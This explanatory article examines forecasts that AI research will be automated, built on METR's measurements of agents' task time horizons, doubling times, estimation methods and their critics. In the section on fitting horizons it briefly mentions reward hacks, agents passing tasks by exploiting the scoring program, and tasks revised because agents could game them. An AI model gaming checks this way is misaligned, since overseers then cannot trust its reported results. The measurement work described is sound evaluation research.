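# Forecasting the automation of AI research from the growth of agents' task time horizons

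## The forecast and the terms it uses

Since 2025, a number of researchers have extended a single trend, the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, to forecast when AI will automate AI research. A task's length is the working time a skilled person needs to complete it. Suppose the best agent today succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that this task length doubles every four months. It reaches 32 hours after four months, 64 after eight and 128 after a year. About six weeks later it passes 167 hours, roughly what one person works in a month. If an agent that can do a month of a researcher's work is enough to automate research, automated research is a little over a year away on these numbers.

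The measure behind the forecast comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR began in 2023 as a spin-off from another AI safety group and is funded mainly by private philanthropy; AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. The example uses round numbers close to METR's own. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months, and METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it was using in mid-2026.

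Forecasters adopted the measure because benchmarks, which are fixed tests for AI models, are useful for a few years at most before models score near the top, and scores on a harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that any task can be placed on a scale by how long a person needs to do it, so one line can run from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, to models that write complex programs.

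### Agents, horizons and whose hours they are

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, usually called a scaffold, that lets it act. The model alone only produces text. The scaffold gives the model a task, then carries out the commands it writes (such as running a script or opening a file) and returns the output until the model submits an answer or hits a limit on time or text. The scaffold affects performance a little. When METR moved its tests to new software, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower than before on the same tasks.

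An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and its 80% horizon is shorter. To estimate horizons, METR times professionals on a fixed collection of tasks, called the task suite, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the suite. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on graphics processors takes eight hours.

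The hours in a "16-hour horizon" measure how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent works. Confusing the two is common enough that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, addresses the mistake first in its frequently asked questions. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer steps, since they often write the code in one go and have less to look up.

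The horizon also does not measure how long an agent keeps working. An agent could run for a week and have a horizon of minutes, if it spends the week on a long string of small jobs. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. A task is long in METR's sense when its parts depend on one another. Debugging a complicated system is the standard example, because each repair brings up a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

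The humans in the definition are METR's testers, who are skilled and have about five years of relevant experience on average, but start each task without prior context, like a freelancer or a new hire. People who already know a project are much quicker. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. So a 16-hour horizon may represent much less than two days of an established employee's work.

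### Doubling times and work-months

The doubling time is the calendar time in which the best available model's horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the agent in the opening example would need almost two years to get from 16 hours to a month of work, instead of thirteen or fourteen months. Much of the dispute over dates is therefore about the doubling time.

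Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how the method is used and how quickly it can go wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that she started in January from the longest measured 50% horizon, about five hours. The long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth was real. By early March, METR had already estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative.

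A work-month is about 167 hours of human work, or 21 eight-hour days. Kwa and colleagues use this conversion because people do not work around the clock. A calendar month has about 730 hours. With a four-month doubling time, a forecaster who mistakenly used that figure as the target would put the date more than eight months too late.

### What "automating AI research" can mean

"Automation of AI research" can mean very different things. In the mildest sense, people run the project and agents do pieces of it. A researcher chooses the question and designs the experiment, then has an agent write the training script or watch the run overnight. AI companies already work this way. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and humans were still central to the work.

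Automation in this mild sense already matters, even without agents that have month-long time horizons. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and found that the company had made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's judgment that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, while human researchers were still in control and AI served largely as a research assistant.

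In a stronger sense, which the work-month stands for, an agent completes a month-long research project alone. It would have to read the earlier work, decide which experiments are worth running, drop the ones that fail and write up the rest. A person might see the project only at its start and end.

In a further stage, AI systems would do research without people. They would choose the projects as well as carry them out, and would design and build their own successors, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. There is some evidence that models are worse at choosing projects than at carrying them out. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

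Forecasters often give dates without making clear which of these they mean. The blogger Zvi makes this complaint about the forecasts of November 2026 in *Quickly, There's No Time*. His own estimate is for the far end of the range. He thinks the chance of a system in 2027 that can fully automate AI research is a little under 50%. Someone could accept that estimate and still be nearly certain that agents will write most of the code.

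### The claim of March 2025

METR published the trend in March 2025, in a paper by Kwa and colleagues and a shorter announcement. The revised paper covers 170 tasks and models released from 2019 to 2025. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, the best model in the set, had one of 110 minutes. The abstract uses this trend to forecast that within five years AI systems will be capable of automating many software tasks that take humans a month, provided that "these results generalize to real-world software tasks".

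Extending the trend line put a horizon of one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, with a central estimate of mid-2029, though the paper's discussion section gives mid-2030 as the later end. Models from 2024 and 2025 had improved faster, and on their trend alone half the probability fell in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues warned that these ranges account only for noise in the data. They thought most of the uncertainty came from whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resembled real work.

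METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, states the forecast more loosely than the technical paper. It concludes that if the trend lasts to the end of the decade, frontier systems will be capable of carrying out month-long projects autonomously. That sentence omits the condition about real work and the word "software". In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus accused METR of dropping the paper's careful qualifications in its blog and tweets. He has a point about this sentence, although METR acknowledges near the beginning of the announcement that the link between measured capability and real-world impact is unclear.

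Many readers then drew stronger conclusions than either text. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that people were taking the paper as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, when METR had tested only software and closely related work. The paper does not forecast automated AI research either, but mentions it in the extrapolation as one of the things that might speed up the trend. Other people extended the forecast from month-long software tasks to month-long research projects, which requires additional assumptions.

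### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the forecast rests on seven premises. The sections that follow test them in turn.

1. *METR measures the horizon well enough.* The long tasks are the weak spot, because timing people on them is slow and expensive. In January 2026 METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. An error here may do less damage to the trend than to the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the treatment of human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

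2. *The horizon grows regularly.* A forecaster needs one doubling time, and METR's data give several: 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 since 2023, 89 since 2024. There is also a question whether one doubling is as hard as the next. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

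3. *Some target horizon corresponds to the automation of research.* The target horizon is the one that a forecaster takes as sufficient for a stated degree of automation. A work-month is the usual choice. Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for it, neither specific to AI research: an AI that could outdo most experts given a month would be able to write large applications or make scientific discoveries, and a month is about when new employees start to be useful.

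4. *The chosen success rate is adequate.* Most of the headline figures are 50% horizons. An agent that fails every second month-long project may still be valuable if failures are cheap to spot, and close to useless if they are not. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

5. *The result holds for machine-learning research.* METR's suite mixes software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. The 2025 version had seven dedicated machine-learning research tasks, all rated at eight hours. METR itself expects horizons to differ greatly from one field to another.

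6. *The result holds for real work.* METR's standard tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and an automatic check of success. Workplace tasks are seldom like that. As Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, the goal may shift along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

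7. *The trend continues until the horizon reaches the target.* Kwa and colleagues thought that training models specifically to act as agents would more likely speed growth up, and that limits on computing power could slow it down. Automation of AI research would probably speed it up as well, which makes the forecast partly circular: the thing forecast could begin to move its own date before it fully arrives.

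Some errors in these premises would damage the forecast more than others. If METR's horizons are too long by a constant factor, the forecast date moves back by a fixed amount and the argument still holds. METR noted in its announcement that a tenfold error delays the date by about two years at a seven-month doubling time. At a four-month doubling time, the delay is only about 13 months. An error in the growth rate is worse because the delay is no longer fixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that both the horizons and their growth rate are wrong for real research. By his calculation, METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, and the internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would predict. A 33-fold gap alone is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month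 pace. If the gap is also widening, no fixed delay corrects the forecast, and METR's trend line can date progress only on METR's own tasks.

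## How a time horizon is estimated

Calculating a time horizon from METR's timed tasks and agent runs takes only a few steps. Most of the disagreement is about the human completion times used in the calculation.

### The tasks and the people who time them

The 170 tasks in the 2025 paper come from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning engineering. In one of these, the person or agent has to restore a neural network's scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for its inputs). The other 66 tasks, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, like the question about the shell script.

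METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) concedes that the error bars would be very wide without these tasks and that some other easy benchmarks are of better quality. One of the paper's main authors, who wrote the note, thinks this does little harm because the slope of the trend comes out much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

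A program scores every attempt, and METR converts the score to pass or fail. On HCAST tasks with a graded score, an attempt passes if it reaches the target that the human testers also aimed for. On RE-Bench, the passing score is the average that people reached in seven to nine hours.

Researchers time professionals on the tasks, giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals are called baseliners, and their timed attempts are called baselines. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. They had no baselines for 21 HCAST tasks, so they relied on a researcher's estimate of how long those tasks would take.

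Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. Where several people succeeded, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needed one hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that a few people take far longer than the rest and METR did not want them to dominate. According to METR's January note, the ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer.

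Leaving out the failures matters because people failed almost half of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes people like them more than six hours. Rein acknowledges this in the interview and mentions survival analysis, a method from medicine for patients whose outcome is still unknown when a study ends, but he thinks METR would need more attempts per task to use it well. According to the January note, baseliners also often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account in the reanalysis of November 2026, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%, so leaving out the failures makes agents look weaker than they are.

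### From passes and failures to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times (eight in the 2025 paper, six by mid-2026). METR then searches the runs for reward hacks, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Human reviewers decide which runs to re-score.

METR fits each agent's results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. The probability p that the agent completes a task of length t is

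p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Kwa and colleagues write the same formula with logarithms, as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). They fit two numbers for each agent, h and β. The first is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The second sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. Because p depends on t only through the ratio of t to h, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight hours to sixteen.

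Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of three tasks, which take people one hour, four hours and 16 hours. It succeeds eight times on the first, five times on the second and twice on the third. The values h = 4 hours and β = 1 fit these results exactly, since the formula then gives 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 for the first task, 0.5 for the second and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for the third. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore four hours. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which here is one hour. The formula also predicts a one-in-three chance of success on an eight-hour task, a length the agent never tried.

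Real results never lie exactly on the curve, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. HCAST tasks come in families of similar tasks, and METR gives these less weight by multiplying each task's weight by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of four tasks therefore counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

METR estimates the trend with a second fit, a straight line through the logarithms of leading models' horizons plotted against their release dates. The slope gives the doubling time, which is 207 days in the revised paper, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

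### Where the error bars come from

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on random variations of the data. To create each variation, it samples from the original task families, then from the tasks in each chosen family, then from the runs of each chosen task, with repeats allowed at every step. It does this thousands of times, refitting the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting time horizon estimates.

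These intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the original suite gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, its author has no idea whether the true value is three and a half hours or six and a half. Rein wrote on Twitter, in a post quoted by Lee, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper end is harder to estimate because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the length at which it starts to fail, and by early 2026 the suite had few of those left.

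The slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for models, so if the sampled tasks happen to include many that are easy for models, every model's estimated horizon rises. This shifts the trend line up but barely changes its slope.

### What the larger suite changed

In January 2026 METR moved to the larger suite, TH1.1. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could game the task.

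| | 2025 suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The additional long tasks narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the lengths of most long tasks are still estimates. Rein describes one such task from memory in the interview. The task is to find two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting files. He believes METR only ever estimated how long a person would need.

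The new tasks also made the trend steeper, because they lowered the early horizons and raised the later ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time falls just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of theirs. The slope may be more certain than the horizons, but it still depends on which tasks METR includes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses TH2, the longer tasks of November 2026, which will raise the same question.

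### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's search for the most probable h and β mistakenly included a penalty that grew with the square of β and so favoured shallow curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to keep a fit from following noise, but there was no good reason to pull these slopes towards zero. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

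A hypothetical example shows why the mistake lengthened strong models' horizons. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its attempts at four-hour tasks, and the suite has almost no tasks long enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate then depends on extending the fitted curve past four hours. With β = 1, the curve reaches 50% at 16 hours. With β = 0.9, the curve is slightly shallower and reaches 50% at 18.7 hours, 17% later. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon instead.

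The mistake therefore exaggerated growth slightly. Horizons on TH1.1 doubled about six and a half times between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Reducing the last value by 20% removes a third of one doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly 5%.

The same post shows how much the newest horizons depend on the choice of curve. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Changing the results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its horizon to nine hours. The horizon fell despite the better results because the logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks. A few silly failures there make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two.

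A few tasks can affect the estimate as much as the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of problem. Most of the alternatives in the post give recent models shorter 50% horizons than the published ones, though still within the published intervals. A forecast that starts from a published horizon of early 2026 is therefore more likely to start too high than too low.

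### What errors in the human times do to the trend

The fit treats each task's length as exactly known, but the lengths are rough estimates. According to the March post's estimates, 80% of individual baselines fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Even if these errors are purely random, the tasks that look longest will tend to be those whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the suite's range. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though the post stresses that this range is uncertain. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 would hardly change.

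ErnestScribbler's reanalysis hardly changed the doubling time. Carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. The reanalysis also found that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if all the baseliners were slower than they should be, or all faster, by as much as one person typically differs from another. A published horizon of 12 hours could then be five hours or 28.

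Such an error does not change the doubling time, because the probabilities in the formula depend only on the ratio t/h. Suppose METR's baseliners take k times as long as they should on every task, so that each length t enters the data as k × t. The ratio stays the same if h is also multiplied by k, so the fit returns the same β and a horizon k times too long for every agent. On a logarithmic scale, the trend line moves up by log k and keeps its slope. With k = 2.3, the shift is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of 131 days.

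An error that varies with the length of the task changes the slope. If the recorded length grows as t^γ, where t is the true length, one real doubling of the horizon shows up as γ doublings, and the measured doubling time is the real one divided by γ. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks, a bias of this kind that can't be tested with the public data. The recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, γ would be below 1, and agents would be improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

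METR argues in its January note that such an error could not have much effect, because the task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000. The formula supports this for the long trend. If one-minute tasks have the right length but tasks recorded at 16 hours really take eight, and the error grows evenly in between, then γ is about 1.1 and a measured doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a real one of about 146.

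The argument is much weaker for recent years. Suppose the recorded lengths are right up to two hours, but tasks recorded at 16 hours really take eight. A horizon that seems to have grown from two hours to 16 (three doublings) has then grown only to eight (two doublings), so the real doubling time over that stretch is 1.5 times the measured one. Most of the long tasks have no baselines, so a consistent bias in guessing their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025, a worry the January note credits to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author. Cotra also gave the guessed times as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. The forecasts with the earliest dates depend on the recent, fast doubling time, so they depend most on these guessed lengths.

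### Whether METR timed the right people

Witkin makes the harshest criticism of the human times in *Against the METR graph*. METR recruited its 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the 2025 paper had about three successful baselines per task, often by the same few people. Witkin considers it absurd to call the result the time that "humans" need. He also objects to the pay, which was $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest on a task. Anyone who did not expect to be the fastest earned more by working slowly.

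Much of this is fair, and METR had already conceded part of it. METR warns on its page of measurements that the task lengths are probably too long, since the baseliners start without context. The January note adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. Rein argues in AXRP that timing random passers-by would be useless, and that METR wanted people who might do such tasks for a living. This answers Witkin only in part, since he wants a random sample of engineers and expects specialists in each task's field to be quicker.

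Both sides accept, then, that the horizons are too long when measured against experts at their own jobs, but they disagree about the trend. Witkin argues that specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which cannot get much shorter. If so, γ, as defined above, would be greater than 1 and the real doubling time would be longer than METR's. This is possible, but some of Witkin's own evidence suggests the opposite. When METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines, they found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A fixed delay like that inflates the times for short tasks by the largest proportion, which makes growth look slower than it is. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

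Witkin is also right that METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, but his guess that this uncertainty would be enormous did not hold up. ErnestScribbler's 14% is the best available figure, although it covers only the variation among the people METR timed and doesn't measure any error from timing the wrong people.

METR's defenders also point to other benchmarks on which horizons have grown exponentially. In a comment at Transformer, which published the article, Witkin replied that many of those horizons rest on annotators' guesses about how long the tasks take humans, and that AI companies train their models for all of those benchmarks. If so, the benchmarks may share the same errors, which makes their agreement weaker support than it seems.

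### Whether length measures difficulty

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all, so better baseliners would not satisfy them. The time it takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, while the time it takes to answer a question depends on the question, what the person knows and what they can look up. Marcus and Davis call the four-minute horizon that METR's chart gave GPT-4 in 2025 completely arbitrary. They think someone could probably put together one set of counting and question-answering tasks that takes people 30 seconds on average and another that takes them 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right.

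The objection is a good one for single horizons, and METR's data support it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length decides most of those outcomes. The January note reports a more awkward case from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success. The note describes the reason as still unknown.

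Across METR's whole suite, though, task length predicts success well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of a task's human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. Marcus and Davis's thought experiment shows that a different collection of tasks would give different horizons, but it would upset the trend only if it also favoured new models over old ones, as the move to TH1.1 did to some extent. Marcus has since put less weight on the objection. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he grants for the sake of argument that METR made the graph carefully, and attacks the 50% success rate instead.

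Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, also pointed out that timing only people who can do a task can hide how much expertise it requires. Most adults can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand in a couple of minutes. Far fewer can solve a simple differential equation, but those who can may take no longer, so the two tasks would look equally hard. Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose, because models could already solve mathematics olympiad problems that defeat nearly everyone but still failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He hopes that human time, with expertise factored out, tracks something like the number of actions a task requires, though he calls that idea "mushy" and the question open. He also admits that the task suite does not follow this principle strictly, and describes the MD5 task as more a test of expertise than of carrying out a long sequence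 of steps.

Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to test how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that the assumption nearly holds, except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Once a model can do two-minute tasks, the next four doublings therefore require little extra ability. On TH1.1, the leading models crossed most of that range as their time horizon rose from three and a half minutes with GPT-4 in early 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A doubling time measured from 2023 therefore includes several easy doublings, and a forecaster who extends it to a work-month assumes that the harder ones will come just as fast.

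## How models released since 2025 compare with the published trend

If time horizons have kept doubling every seven months, as in the trend METR published in March 2025, each new leading model should fall near the extrapolated trend line. Enough models have been released since then to check whether they do.

The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic released it the month before METR published the trend. Its 50% horizon on TH1.1 is 60 minutes. The table extends that horizon to the release dates of later models, doubling it every seven months and, for comparison, every four.

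| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured 50% horizon (95% interval) | Predates the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) | yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | yes |
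| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.8 hours | 10 hours | about 16 hours, at the suite's limit | no |

The first three measurements come from METR's January 2026 re-estimate. Lee took the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's page in April. Marcus reports the 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May.

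Task horizons have grown faster than the published trend, which predicted a doubling every seven months. The measured horizon was 1.7 times the predicted one for o3, about twice for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about four times for the two models from 2026. An error in the starting point alone would have put every model off by the same factor, so the growing ratio means the predicted growth rate was too low.

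The measured horizons are 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the four-month line predicts, and this ratio shows no clear trend over time. We would expect roughly this pattern if the line's growth rate were correct but its starting point slightly too low. The March correction might explain some of the difference. If it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the horizon would be 4.3 hours, just under the line.

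Kwa and colleagues had noticed in 2025 that the newest models were improving faster, and had calculated earlier dates from that faster rate. But their headline figure was a doubling time of seven months, and most people used that.

### Whether noise could explain the miss

After a year, the predictions from the two growth rates differ by little more than a factor of two, and METR's intervals are wider than that. The seven-month rate might therefore still be right.

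On TH1.1, each of the four intervals in the table lies entirely above the seven-month line, although the lower end of o3's interval is only three minutes above it. All four also contain the four-month prediction. This comparison treats the 60-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as exact, but its interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon was 106 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its range, then the horizon tripled in a little over 11 months. The doubling time would be 218 days, almost exactly the published rate. However, both errors would have to be near their limits and in opposite directions, whereas much of the noise shifts all models' horizons the same way.

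Mistakes in the task lengths are a more serious possibility, since METR estimated most of the long ones without timing anyone doing them. To bring Claude Opus 4.6 down to 3.1 hours, METR would have to have overestimated the length of tasks of around 12 hours by a factor of four while getting one-hour tasks right. An overestimate by a factor of two seems plausible, but it would still leave the model at six hours, well above the seven-month line, and imply that time horizons double about every 134 days.

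The old prediction, that horizons double every seven months, has its strongest support on METR's original task suite. METR made the forecast using those tasks, so they are arguably the fairer test, and growth on them was slower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on this suite. GPT-5 reached 138 minutes in August 2025, close to what doubling every four months from that point would give. In November, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 173 minutes, closer to the 134 minutes expected from seven-month doubling than to the 257 expected from four-month doubling. It was reasonable to conclude that week that the old prediction was holding up. Claude Opus 4.5, released days later, reached 289 minutes, above both predictions.

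Even that model's interval on the old suite, from 110 minutes to 21 hours, included the 136 minutes expected from a seven-month doubling time. In January 2026, METR wrote that its 2025 measurements were consistent with the historical rate. That claim was defensible, if generous, for the old tasks, but much harder to defend for the new ones. Three weeks later came the result for Claude Opus 4.6, a time horizon of 12 hours.

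### Why there are several doubling times

Forecasters quote at least five doubling times from METR's data, and the shortest is less than half the longest. Listing them in days understates how much they differ in practice, so the table also gives the factor by which the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Models included | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
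| 207 days | 3.4 times | 2019 to 2025, up to o3 | 2025 suite |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 2019 to November 2025 | 2025 suite |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 |
| 129 days | 7.1 times | 2023 to 2026 | METR's data as of October 2026 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 |

Most of the spread in doubling-time estimates comes from the choice of starting year. Horizons grew more slowly before 2024 than after it, so leaving out the early models shortens the estimated doubling time. The speedup is also visible in the measured horizons, without fitting a curve. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the best horizon rose from 3.5 to 60 minutes, doubling about every 174 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 97 days.

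Changing the task suite also affects the measured trend, as the move to TH1.1 showed, but it hardly changes the trend since 2019. METR never ran the models from before 2023 on TH1.1, so it combined their old horizons with the new horizons of later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. The combined series fits a straight line slightly less well than the old one did, as one would expect if growth had sped up during the period.

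The 89-day figure is the least certain of the five. In January, TH1.1 had horizons for only 14 models. Eleven of them had been the best available when they came out, and a fit that starts in 2024 uses only some of those. METR published an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the doubling time since 2024. With so few models, the most recent one strongly affects the result. The doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 is the 97 days given above, but excluding METR's public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to just over seven hours and lengthens the doubling time to about 120 days.

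*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong responding to the January update, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. The tenfold rate is a doubling every 110 days, which is between METR's two figures. The post predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in the following months showed no slowdown, though Mythos was too close to the limit of what the task suite can measure to provide strong evidence.

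Most later estimates of the doubling time are near four months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether firms will write their own software instead of buying it, calculates a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. This is a useful update but not independent support, because it uses METR's horizon data. It does show that the 2026 models barely changed the doubling time since 2023. Compared with that trend, the 12-hour result was not much of a surprise. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon reaches almost 16 hours by February 2026 if the trend starts from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, but only about six hours if it starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

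Press reports sometimes attribute the new rate to METR's original plot. Newsroom America, for example, describes that plot as showing a doubling every four months, when it actually showed a doubling every seven months.

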